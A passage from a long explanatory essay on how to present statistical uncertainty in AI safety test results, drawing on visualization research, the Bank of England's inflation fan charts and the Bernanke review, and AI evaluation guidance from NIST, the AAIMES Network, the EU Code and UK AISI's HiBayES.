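A second experiment, with 1,830 people after exclusions, added two displays. One showed confidence intervals on an axis long enough to fit the prediction intervals. The other was an animation (a hypothetical outcome plot) that showed a random slide of each boulder about two and a half times a second. For the same small advantage, people were willing to pay 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the longer axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation.

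Participants then placed 100 balls in 20 bins to show how far they thought 100 slides of each boulder would go. Those who had seen confidence intervals got the averages about right but put the balls too close together, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres. Those who had seen prediction intervals or the animation produced a standard deviation of about 17.5 metres, closer to the true value of 15.3.

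A full confidence curve would probably encourage the same error, because the confidence levels it adds also describe only the average, not individual slides. The curves for the two boulders would be narrow spikes more than eight standard errors apart. With 100,000 slides they would be ten times narrower, but the special boulder would still win only 57% of the time.

The same thing can happen when people compare AI models. Suppose an old model passes 70% of 10,000 test items and a new one passes 72%. Their 95% intervals are 69.1% to 70.9% and 71.1% to 72.9%, so the two curves would look clearly separate. But if the models' results on each item are independent, the new model does better on 21.6% of items, does worse on 19.6%, and ties on the rest. A customer who saw only the curves might expect a much more noticeable improvement.

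This is less of a problem for a single harm rate. If 0.4% of responses are harmful, readers can take that rate as the chance that any one response is harmful. The error is more likely with averages of scores, times or ratios, such as the average ratio in the résumé study by Wilson and colleagues.

It also depends on what the reader has to decide. Hofman and colleagues asked about a person's own outcome, and noted that policymakers may care more about the average. A regulator checking whether a model's average harm rate is below a limit needs to know how precisely the tester has measured that average, which a prediction interval doesn't show. The researchers didn't test whether people who see prediction intervals misjudge the average's precision. They considered printing both kinds of graph but thought doubling the number of plots could burden readers. An audit could instead show the curve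 for the average and state in words how much individual results vary, although the researchers' results with captions suggest that words won't entirely fix the problem.

### Turning a distribution into dots

Some of the most successful displays replace the area under a curve with objects people can count. A quantile dotplot divides a distribution into equally likely parts and draws each as a dot, stacking the dots where the distribution is dense. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, use 20 dots to show a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, so each dot represents a 5% chance. The forecast has a mean of 34°F and a standard deviation of 2°F, which puts about three dots below freezing. A reader can count them to get about a 15% chance of a temperature below freezing.

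According to a review of earlier experiments, people who used dotplots remembered distributions better and gave more consistent probability estimates than people who used density curves. Dotplots also led to better decisions about risks than intervals, density curves or text. Kay and Hullman, who co-wrote the review with others, have worked on several of the displays it recommends, but the advantage of dotplots has appeared in multiple separate studies.

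People generally seem to find counts easier than probabilities. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which 790 of 1,000 gynaecologists wrongly answered a question about what a breast cancer screening result meant for a patient. After the gynaecologists learned to convert the probabilities into counts, 870 answered correctly.

Counts also help people describe a distribution they have seen. Goldstein and Rothschild flashed 100 numbers at each of 619 online participants and asked what another sample of 100 would look like. People who built a histogram from 100 virtual balls were more accurate than those who answered direct questions about averages and percentiles. The experiment tested how people draw a distribution, not how they read one, but it suggests laypeople can work with a whole distribution in the right format.

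A likelihood curve isn't enough to draw a dotplot for an AI audit, though. Each dot represents an equal chance that the true value is near it, so the auditor first has to choose a prior and calculate a probability distribution. For 4 harmful outputs in 1,000, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible puts 3 of 100 dots above the 1% limit. The standard alternative, which gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%, puts 2 there. A prior equivalent to an earlier test with 20 harmful outputs in 1,000 would put about 84 there.

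The two standard priors give nearly the same dotplot. A dotplot could work well when they agree like this and nobody has much relevant earlier evidence. When there is such evidence, the developer and the regulator may want very different dotplots. The dotplot is therefore better for explaining one party's conclusion to the public than for recording evidence for both parties to use. A report could give specialists the counts and the likelihood curve, and give everyone else a dotplot with its prior clearly stated.

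Like the curves, dotplots leave out doubts about the test itself, but people may be able to take these doubts into account when they are stated separately. Padilla and colleagues showed people a dotplot of a temperature forecast and told them how confident the forecaster was. Participants made more cautious decisions when the forecaster was less sure or the dots were more spread out. An auditor who thinks the prompts were too easy, or the scorer unreliable, could put a simple rating of the test's quality beside the graph.

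### Mistaking likelihood for probability

People will probably misread the height of a likelihood curve as the probability that each value is true, because the curve looks just like a density curve and people already make the same kind of mistake with intervals. They may also naturally read the scale from 0 to 1 as a probability scale.

It is a mistake to read the heights of a likelihood curve as probabilities. For 4 harmful outputs in 1,000, the curve has a height of 0.46 at a harm rate of 0.2%, 1 at 0.4% and 0.68 at 0.6%. These heights add up to more than 2, but the probabilities of three different rates can't add up to more than 1. The height of 1 means only that no other rate fits the data better. At the 1% limit the height is 0.095, which a reader might take as a 9.5% chance that the model breaks the limit. With a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the chance is about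 3%.

That mistake makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but the same misreading would be falsely reassuring when a test finds no harmful output. If 520 prompts produce none, the curve peaks at a harm rate of zero, with a height of 1, and a reader could easily conclude that the model is certain to be harmless. Suppose someone thought before the test that the harm rate was either zero or 0.1%, with equal probability. The curve's height at 0.1% is 0.59, so after the test they should put the chance of a zero rate at 1 / (1 + 0.59), or 63%.

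The misreading is sometimes harmless. Someone who only wants to know which of two harm rates fits the data better will get the right answer even if they misread the curve. With plenty of data and little earlier evidence, a range's share of the area under the curve is also close to the probability a Bayesian would calculate for that range. The misreading causes errors when people read individual heights as chances, or when the prior matters.

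Existing experiments don't measure how often laypeople would read a likelihood curve as a probability, and in some of them that reading would count as success. Correll and Gleicher asked people how likely the outcome marked by a red dot was, and expected the answers to follow the density curve. Average ratings followed it fairly closely, but individual ratings clearly did so only when people had also given the expected answer about higher or lower. That standard was sensible for forecasts of elections and snowfall, but people who answered the same way from a likelihood curve would be misreading it.

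Hullman (2016), in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, explains why it is hard to define a right answer. Researchers who ask for the probability that the true value lies in a particular range must supply a prior and calculate the Bayesian answer. They can instead ask about something repeatable, such as where the average of a new sample would fall.

The format of a question also affects how many errors researchers find. Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018), in *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, surveyed 101 students about how likelihood is spread across a confidence interval. When students chose from fixed options, 39% of their answers had the wrong shape, compared with 85% when the questions were open-ended. Many students also believed that the likelihood changes sharply at the ends of the interval. A likelihood curve has no edge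 there, so it would correct that belief directly, but readers might then mistake the curve's height for a probability.

Researchers could test this cheaply by showing laypeople and regulatory staff the result of 4 in 1,000 as counts, a 95% interval, two nested intervals, a likelihood curve or a dotplot. They could then ask participants which of two harm rates fits the data better and by how much, and whether the graph alone gives the chance that the model is over the limit. The correct answer to the last question is no for the likelihood curve and, given the stated prior, yes for the dotplot.

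Better labels might help. Rafi and Greenland prefer "compatibility" to "confidence" partly to discourage people from reading the 95% as a probability. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) recommends "plausibility" for similar reasons. It argues that students who learn that plausibility follows different rules from probability will be less likely to treat a small p-value as direct support for the alternative. That may work in a statistics course, but the public will probably think "plausible" and "probable" mean much the same thing.

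Changing the scale might be safer than changing the word. Rafi and Greenland also convert p-values into bits of information by taking the negative base-2 logarithm, so 0.05 becomes 4.3 bits. One bit is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads once. For the test with 4 harmful outputs in 1,000, the one-sided p-value of 0.029 at the 1% limit becomes 5.1 bits. If the true rate were 1%, a count that low would be about as surprising as five heads in a row. Readers couldn't mistake 5.1 for a probability, though some might still take it as the odds that the model is safe.

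### Trust in a number with a range

Developers might worry that showing any uncertainty will make people trust their results less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including the comparison of different widths described earlier.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and some read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The drop for the range wasn't statistically significant.

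In the first four experiments combined, ranges reduced trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Verbal warnings reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. A developer that writes "results may vary" could therefore lose more trust than one that prints an interval, while giving readers less information.

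The last experiment tested 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. One version said that unemployment had risen to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of that version thought the figure slightly more uncertain than readers who saw no range did, but trusted it just as much. The researchers recommend that news reports give a range with a central estimate.

The width of a range also made a small difference to trust. In the second experiment, people who got the smallest statement of uncertainty, whether in numbers or words, rated the source's trustworthiness at 4.34, compared with 4.01 for the middle one and 4.23 for the largest. The rating for the largest wasn't significantly different from either of the others, so there is no clear sign that wide intervals reduce trust or that a reporter should use a low confidence level to avoid them.

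In the fourth experiment, with a nationally representative British sample, people with negative views of immigration trusted migration statistics less to begin with, but they reacted to the range much as others did. Dieckmann and colleagues found that worldviews affect which values within a range people think are likely, so readers could trust an interval equally and still disagree about what it means.

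The experiments covered official statistics and didn't use graphs. An AI company that tests its own product has a financial interest in the result, so readers may be more suspicious of any uncertainty it reports, or they may give it more credit for admitting uncertainty. Stating the uncertainty didn't significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments, so a developer shouldn't expect to gain trust by publishing a full curve.

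## The Bank of England's fan charts

People in most of these experiments saw an unfamiliar graph for a few minutes, while readers of the Bank of England's forecasts have had decades to get used to its fan charts. The Bank, which sets UK interest rates to keep inflation near 2%, has published its inflation forecast as a fan chart since February 1996, with shaded ranges at several probability levels. In 2024 an outside reviewer recommended abolishing the charts.

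### From one band to a fan

From 1993 the Bank drew its inflation forecast as a line with a single shaded band around it. The band extended on each side by the average size of the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, so inflation should normally have landed inside it just over half the time. *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998) explains that readers concentrated on the line and made too much of small changes in it. They also often took the edges of the band as upper and lower limits on inflation, although inflation had more than a 40% chance of landing outside. The article gives no figures on how common this mistake was, but readers could make the same mistake with an audit report that prints a single interval.

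The fan chart replaced the single band with nine probability levels. The darkest band has a 10% chance of containing inflation at a given date. Each lighter pair of bands, one above and one below, adds another 10 percentage points until the fan covers 90%. The remaining 10% of the probability lies outside the fan. The fan widens over time because the distant future is harder to forecast.

A vertical slice through the fan is a density curve for inflation, seen from above. The two edges of each band are inflation rates with equal density, so the Bank finds the bands by cutting the curve at a series of heights. An auditor gets a likelihood interval in much the same way, by cutting a likelihood curve.

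The Bank originally drew the density curve using three numbers from its Monetary Policy Committee, the group that sets interest rates. The first was the most likely inflation rate. The second was the amount of uncertainty, which started from past forecast errors and could be raised or lowered by the committee. The third was the balance of risks, meaning how far the average of all possible outcomes lay above or below the most likely one.

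The committee built up the balance of risks from particular worries. In 1997, for instance, several building societies became banks and their customers received windfalls. The Bank expected people to spend only a little of this money in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to be above its forecast than below it. In such cases the staff reran the forecast with the alternative assumption, and the committee assigned that assumption a probability. If higher spending would add 2 percentage points to inflation and had a one-in-five chance of happening, it would add 0.4 points to the balance of risks.

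The resulting curve is a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another with a different width. In an invented example, the most likely inflation rate is 2.5%, and the standard deviations are 1 point for the lower half and 1.5 points for the upper half. The average is then about 2.9%, 0.4 points above the most likely rate. The table compares this fan with a symmetrical one whose standard deviation is 1.25 points.

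| Chance of containing inflation | Symmetrical fan | Fan with upward risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% to 2.7% | 2.4% to 2.7% |
| 30% | 2.0% to 3.0% | 2.1% to 3.1% |
| 60% | 1.4% to 3.6% | 1.7% to 3.8% |
| 90% | 0.4% to 4.6% | 0.9% to 5.0% |

The chance of inflation above 4% is about 12% in the symmetrical fan and 19% in the lopsided one. The average of the lopsided fan lies outside its darkest band, so a reader who looks only at that band will miss the committee's warning.

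### A judgement about the future

Britton and colleagues openly described the fan as the committee's subjective assessment, and according to the note under the chart, nobody could assess the probabilities precisely. Two competent committees could draw different fans from the same data, whereas any auditor who finds 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 independent trials has to draw the same likelihood curve, which anyone with the counts can check.

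The fan also differs from a likelihood curve in that it gives probabilities for future inflation rates. A 10% band means a 10% chance that inflation will fall within it, but a likelihood curve can't be read that way. An auditor can narrow a likelihood curve by running more trials, while the Bank has to wait to see what inflation turns out to be.

Because the Bank published nine levels, it couldn't pick a convenient one, but its committee could still choose the width and skew of the whole fan. Kate Barker, a member from 2001 to 2010, recalls taking part in a decision to widen the fans during the financial crisis. During her time, it never seemed appropriate for the committee to say it had become less uncertain.

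### Bernanke's objections

After several years of unusually large forecast errors, the Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke called the construction of the fans "uncomfortably ad hoc". He accepted past errors as a defensible starting point for the fans, but the committee's changes to their width and lean seemed to him to have little or no basis in data, and so gave "a false sense of precision".

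The fans for different quantities were also hard to reconcile. A change in the risks to inflation should usually change the risks to unemployment and growth too, but the committee didn't account for this systematically when it adjusted the fans. Doing so would take hundreds of simulations with different combinations of economic shocks, which Bernanke considered impractical.

Bernanke doubted that readers learned anything from the fan charts that they couldn't get from the record of past forecast errors and a written account of the risks. Most of the journalists and market participants interviewed for the review also thought the charts did little to teach people how uncertain forecasts are, which might otherwise have been a reason to keep them. The charts got little attention from the public, and the media rarely showed them.

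The review therefore recommended eliminating the fan charts. It proposed that the Bank instead convey its uncertainty in a regular section with a chart of past forecast errors, an analysis of recent ones and a description of the main risks. The Bank would also publish selected scenarios showing what would happen to the economy if, for example, energy prices rose sharply.

### What the Bank has published since

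The Bank of England (2024) responded on the day the review came out and committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It conceded that the fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, but left open whether scenarios could replace them.

The Bank has kept the charts but removed the part that Bernanke criticised most. In October 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the fans would continue "for now", using only past forecast errors. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the chart.

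In April 2026 the war in Iran made energy prices so uncertain that the Bank of England published three scenarios instead of a single forecast, as Reuters (2026) reported. The Bank had returned to a central forecast by July. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contains fan charts for inflation, growth and unemployment, more than two and a half years after Bernanke recommended eliminating them. The charts now have three levels, 30%, 60% and 90%, instead of the original nine.

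These fans still depend partly on judgement. The Bank matches their width to its forecast errors since 2004 but leaves out those from the pandemic, which it considers exceptional. That is reasonable if nothing similar is likely soon, but it probably makes the fans narrower, and a reader who expects more shocks of that size should want wider ones.

The November report also has two scenarios. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0% in the central forecast, 5.5% in a scenario with higher energy prices and 3.6% in one with weaker demand. These are easier to explain than a fan because each comes with a story. But the Bank's tables don't give the scenarios probabilities, so a reader can't tell from them how likely 5.5% is. The higher scenario is 1.5 points from the central forecast and the lower one only 0.4, but that doesn't necessarily mean the risks lean upwards, because the distances depend on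 which scenarios the Bank chose.

### Economists who wanted to keep the fans

Aikman and Barwell gathered 28 replies from academics, market economists and former Bank officials in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection published by King's College London. Opinion on the fan charts was mixed. Barker agreed that the existing ones had "probably outlived their time", and added that very wide fans can make less informed readers think the Bank doesn't know what it is doing. But Barker suggested that the central forecast might still need a fan, redesigned to show how known shocks could play out. Michael Grady of Aviva Investors called removal a "retrograde step" and wanted the Bank to use the existing fans to explain its forecast better.

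Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics argued that choosing a few scenarios is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan, because there are a huge number of possible scenarios. He also thought Bernanke had misunderstood why people ignored the fans. In Goodhart's view, politicians and journalists want a central forecast that they can rely on and blame if it fails, so they would ignore scenarios on either side of it too. He had considered leaving out the central forecast altogether, but expected "a howl of rage".

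Richard Barwell, one of the editors, argued that Bernanke could have told the Bank to put more work into the fan charts. Interest rates should depend on the whole range of outcomes, and a few scenarios can't show where the average lies. Shamik Dhar of BNY Mellon Investment Management builds a fan chart from scenarios, giving each a probability and its own spread of outcomes and then combining them. This would answer part of Bernanke's complaint, because readers could see which scenarios skewed the fan, although the probabilities would still be somebody's judgement.

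David Aikman, the other editor, pointed out that outsiders can check fans afterwards by counting how often inflation landed in each band, but that it isn't clear how to do this for scenarios. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005) tested the Bank's fans in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, and others have continued the work. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the inflation fans were relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell in the bands about as often as they should, and that the economic growth fans were less so. Statistical models did better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

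Such checks take years. Ten years of quarterly forecasts give only 40 outcomes, and a perfectly calibrated 90% fan would contain about 36 of them. Even if the outcomes were independent, any count from 32 to 39 would be consistent with good calibration. The evidence is weaker than that because one shock can throw off several forecasts in a row.

### Whether the public can read them

Bernanke's evidence about readers came from interviews, mostly with people who follow the Bank professionally. *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, tested fan charts against dot plots, box plots, speedometers and plain ranges on both experts and the general public. Fan charts performed best overall, because people found them easy to use and accurately read both the forecast and its uncertainty.

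In the second part of the study, 1,600 people from a representative UK sample saw either a single forecast or a fan, then learned how far inflation had missed the forecast, then saw an updated forecast in the same format. At each stage they gave their own expectations for inflation over several years. At first, the single forecast kept expectations anchored marginally better. After a miss, expectations became less anchored, especially if inflation had moved away from the target, but the fan considerably reduced this effect. The paper compares the fan to an insurance policy for the Bank's reputation.

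This doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews, because people can understand a chart when an experimenter shows it to them and still never come across it in the news. The experiment is better evidence about understanding than the interviews, which are better evidence about attention. The Bank has an obvious interest in a finding that its charts work, but the comparison with other displays makes that finding more convincing. *Anchors aweigh?* didn't test scenarios, so it provides no evidence on whether Bernanke's replacement for the fan charts would do better or worse.

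The public also consistently underestimated how uncertain the forecasts were. If people do the same with AI tests, a developer that reports only a harm rate will leave them overconfident, and showing the uncertainty could reduce the loss of trust when a later test finds a higher rate. This is a guess, because people learn the inflation rate every month but may never learn a model's true harm rate.

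### Which objections apply to AI safety reports

Bernanke's main objection, that the committee adjusted the fans by hand, mostly doesn't apply to a likelihood or confidence curve. An auditor who has counted 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 independent trials doesn't choose the curve's skew. The objection does apply when the auditor must assume something the data can't test, such as the correlation between related prompts when none of them produced a harmful output. A smooth curve can then suggest the false precision that Bernanke criticized.

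The Bank now calculates the chart by a stated rule and describes its judgement in the accompanying text. An auditor could likewise draw the curve from the counts, state the assumed correlation, and describe any doubts about the prompts or the scorer separately. This would be better than widening the curve by an amount that felt right, because readers who disagreed with the auditor could still use the curve drawn from the counts.

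The Bank's current fans cover more sources of error than an audit's curve. They are based on past forecast errors, which include the effects of bad models, bad judgement and unexpected events, while the audit's curve covers only sampling error. To copy the Bank, an auditor would have to record how earlier test results compared with harm rates in real use, which would take years and require data from developers.

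Linked fans are less of a problem in most AI tests. If an auditor uses separate, unrelated prompts for each kind of harm, the sampling errors are independent and a separate curve for each is fine. Hiring audits are an exception, because every impact ratio has the most-selected group's rate as its denominator, so sampling error in that rate shifts all the curves together.

Scenarios are mainly a tool for forecasting, whereas an audit estimates something about a system that already exists. But the harm rate under next year's users and the effect of a new jailbreak are both forecasts. A likelihood curve can't cover these, but a few scenarios might. Even for the present system, an auditor could show how the result would change if the scorer missed half of all harmful outputs. As with the Bank's scenarios, readers would need to know how plausible the auditor thought each scenario was.

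The objection about attention also applies to AI audits, and may be stronger there. The media rarely showed the Bank's fan charts, even though its forecasts affect mortgages and wages and specialist reporters cover them every quarter. A journalist writing about a new AI model is unlikely to print the likelihood curve from its audit. That matters less if the curve is for regulators and other auditors, who have a reason to look at it, but developers shouldn't expect it to change what the public hears.

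Bernanke's point that readers could get the same information elsewhere is also strong for simple tests, where readers can redraw the curve from the counts. Bernanke recommended that the Bank drop the graphs but wanted it to keep publishing the underlying data in a spreadsheet, because some readers found the data useful. The equivalent for a red-team test would be a file with the number of trials and harmful outputs for each family of prompts. It would take less space than a curve and let readers check for correlation.

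## Reporting guidance for AI evaluations

AI developers can choose how to show the uncertainty in their test results, much as the Bank of England does with its forecasts. Several government bodies have published advice on reporting since 2025, but all of it is voluntary, and none of it sets a confidence level or asks for a full likelihood or confidence curve.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for benchmark tests. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, according to NIST's request for public comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) cover the statistics in a separate report, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

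The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network) links government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 it issued *Best Practice* for outside evaluators who run automated tests. Its Canadian member wrote the network's shorter post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* In Europe, companies with the most capable general-purpose models can follow the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

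| Guidance | Uncertainty | Confidence level | Counts or data | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Confidence intervals or standard errors | None fixed | "Consider" item-level results | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Intervals that fit a stated statistical model | None fixed, 95% in examples | Disclose assumptions | Technical report, binds nobody |
| Canadian post | Confidence intervals in "almost all" evaluations | None fixed, 95% in its example | Describe the data, withhold sensitive items | Advice |
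| AAIMES best practice | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | None fixed | Keep full logs | Advice |
| EU Code of Practice | Uncertainties behind some forecasts | None fixed | Reproducible evaluations | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |

New York's Local Law 144, by comparison, does bind employers and makes them publish counts, but it requires no intervals.

### The wording on intervals

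The AAIMES best practice accepts "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", but a bar of one standard error is about half as long as a 95% interval. Two developers could therefore both follow the advice and draw error bars of very different lengths. The one-standard-error bars that Arawjo criticised would also comply with the advice.

The network also excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so its best practice doesn't explain how to compare a harm rate to a limit. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, because summary statistics are "insufficient on their own". Anyone with those logs could draw a curve, but the network doesn't ask evaluators to publish them.

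The Canadian post proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The post doesn't name a formula, but it gives the counts, so readers can check that those limits match Wilson's formula, while the bell-curve formula gives 76% to 90%.

If the test were repeated on similar questions, the new score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six, but the post describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat. If people who write guidance for evaluators can make this mistake, their readers probably will too.

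It then gives the example of a second model that scores 87, and suggests that overlapping intervals might mean there is "no reason to believe one is better than the other". That claim is too strong. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the p-value for no difference is about 0.43, which is weak evidence of a difference, but someone with flat priors would still put the chance that the second model is better at about 79%.

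If both models answered the same 100 questions, their scores alone don't determine how strong the evidence of a difference is. The models might have disagreed on only four questions, with the second model right on all four, which gives a p-value of 0.125. Or they might have disagreed on 30, with the second model right on 17 and the first on 13, which gives a p-value of 0.58. Separate likelihood curves for the two scores would look the same in both cases, but item-level results would distinguish them.

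NIST's draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. It also advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", according to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) by researchers at Princeton. The researchers want NIST to also ask for the variation between repeated runs of each task, since an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably.

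*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a different NIST draft, is weaker. It proposes a voluntary template that NIST plans to submit as the basis for an international standard. The template's field for the reliability of evaluation results "may include" confidence intervals, but the whole field is optional, so a developer could leave out every measure of uncertainty and still truthfully claim that its document conforms.

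### Which accuracy the curve describes

Before drawing a curve, an evaluator has to decide what its horizontal axis measures. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of that kind).

If the model with 700 passes in 1,000 always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy still has a 95% interval from 67.2% to 72.8%. A developer could therefore shrink the model's confidence curve to a single spike by reporting benchmark accuracy, without changing the confidence level. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

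The summary illustrates the two kinds of variation with a group of models that averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Asking every question more times would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the fallacy score more than in the table score. Making the table score more certain would mostly require new questions.

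Keller and colleagues analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that a statistical model with a separate difficulty for each question often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, though it requires extra assumptions. NIST doesn't insist on this method, because there is "no one-size-fits-all formula", but it wants evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. Reports need that disclosure whether they give a full curve or a single interval.

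### The EU Code

The Code is voluntary but has more legal weight than the other documents. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers can follow the Code or show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

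The AAIMES Network notes that the Code requires model evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. These requirements concern the quality of a test, and a developer could meet them with many report formats.

The Code does accept a whole distribution for one kind of estimate. Each provider must sort risks into tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", with its assumptions and uncertainties. Because this is a forecast, it is more like the Bank of England's fan charts than a likelihood curve from a test.

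### Whole distributions from HiBayES

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built software that produces a whole distribution for each result. Its paper *HiBayES* presents the software as a replacement for simple methods such as t-tests, which often ignore the structure of the data. Evaluators often have to work with small samples because solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in computing.

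HiBayES calculates a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is after the test. The calculation multiplies the height of the likelihood curve at each value by the height of the prior there, then rescales the result so that the total area is 1. For 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 trials, the posterior is proportional to

prior(p) × p⁴ (1 − p)⁹⁹⁶.

If the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood curve and differs only in vertical scale. The area under the posterior to the right of 1% is the probability that the harm rate exceeds 1%, which is not true of the area under the likelihood curve.

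The software uses hierarchical models, which let results in one category inform the estimates in another. Suppose a tester has 50 prompts for a new category of harm, and none produces a harmful output. With a flat prior, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 5.7%. If results from other categories suggest a typical rate of about 1%, the analyst might use a prior worth 2 harmful outputs in 200 trials. The upper limit falls to 1.9%, without a single extra prompt in the new category. (In a real hierarchical model, the software would estimate the strength of this prior from the spread between categories.)

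This is sensible if the new category resembles the old ones, but a developer may have trained its model carefully against the old harms and not at all against the new one. Readers could see from the likelihood curve for 0 in 50 how little direct evidence there is, but not from the posterior alone, so a report that gives a posterior should also give the prior and the counts.

UK AISI plots each posterior with its mean and a 95% credible interval of the most probable values, chosen much as the Bank chooses the bands of its fan charts. In one example, a test of AI agents, the models tended to solve each task either always or never. A beta-binomial fitted best, the kind of statistical model Kaur recommends for prompts that come in families.

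*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a simpler Bayesian approach without a hierarchy. It combines a prior with the result for each item and recommends collecting more samples until the credible interval reaches a preset width. This rule gives a developer less room for manipulation than stopping as soon as the model passes. The paper also recommends declaring a difference between models only when their intervals don't overlap, which is easy to apply but will miss some real differences.

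### From a curve to a decision

None of these distributions is enough for a regulator to decide whether to approve a model. A harm rate can be slightly above or below a limit, but approval is a yes-or-no decision, so the regulator needs a cut-off for the strength of the evidence as well as a limit on the harm rate.

A confidence level such as 95% is the usual cut-off, but it takes no account of what mistakes cost. Kaur derives one that does. Suppose a model is either unsafe, with a harm rate of 1%, or acceptable, with a rate of 0.5%. The regulator should approve it if

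P(unsafe) × cost of releasing an unsafe model ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay,

where both probabilities take the test into account. Rearranging this gives a minimum likelihood ratio. The result must be more probable for an acceptable model than for an unsafe one by a factor of at least

(cost of an unsafe release / cost of a delay) × (prior odds that the model is unsafe).

In Kaur's example, an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the regulator starts with even odds, so the required likelihood ratio is 100 × 1 = 100. Each harmless answer is 0.995 / 0.99 times as probable from the acceptable model as from the unsafe one. The tester therefore needs ln(100) / ln(0.995 / 0.99) = 914.1 harmless answers and no harmful ones, which rounds up to 915. At that point the probability that the model is unsafe has fallen from 50% to about 1%, and the expected loss from releasing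 it (1% of 100) is about the same as the expected loss from delaying it (99% of 1).

This standard is much stricter than the usual one. After 915 clean prompts, the tester could say with 99.99% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%, while 95% confidence requires only 299 clean prompts.

The earlier result of 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 meets a 1% limit at 95% confidence, but it would fail Kaur's rule under these assumptions. The result is only 9.4 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so a regulator who started from even odds would still see about a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. To approve the model, the regulator would have to consider an unsafe release no more than about nine times as bad as a delay. The regulator can calculate the 9.4 by comparing the likelihood curve's heights at the two rates, but not from a 95% upper bound of 0.91% alone. This is probably the best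 practical reason to give regulators the curve, or at least the counts.

The number of clean prompts needed depends heavily on which rate counts as acceptable. The tester needs 459 if that rate is 0% instead of 0.5%, and 4,562 if it is 0.9%. Kaur's choice of half the unsafe rate matches the 50% improvements that developers often claim, but the regulator would have to justify it for each harm. The true harm rate may also be neither of the two rates being compared, such as 0.7%.

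People would also argue over the prior odds and how serious each kind of error is. A developer that thinks the odds are ten to one in favour of safety needs a factor of only 10, and could lobby for that as hard as the tobacco companies fought EPA's 90% intervals. But a regulator that requires 95% confidence for every harm is also making an unstated judgement about how serious the errors are.

### Fixing the level or publishing every level

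A regulator could fix the confidence level before the test so that developers can't pick a convenient one. It could also require them to publish the whole curve.

Fixing the confidence level gives everyone the same verdict and keeps the usual error-rate guarantee, provided the tester also fixes the formula, whether the bound is one-sided, and the rule for stopping the test. Kaur wants evaluators to register such decisions beforehand. The AAIMES best practice describes preregistration as approving the experiments and a draft of the report before setting up the model for testing.

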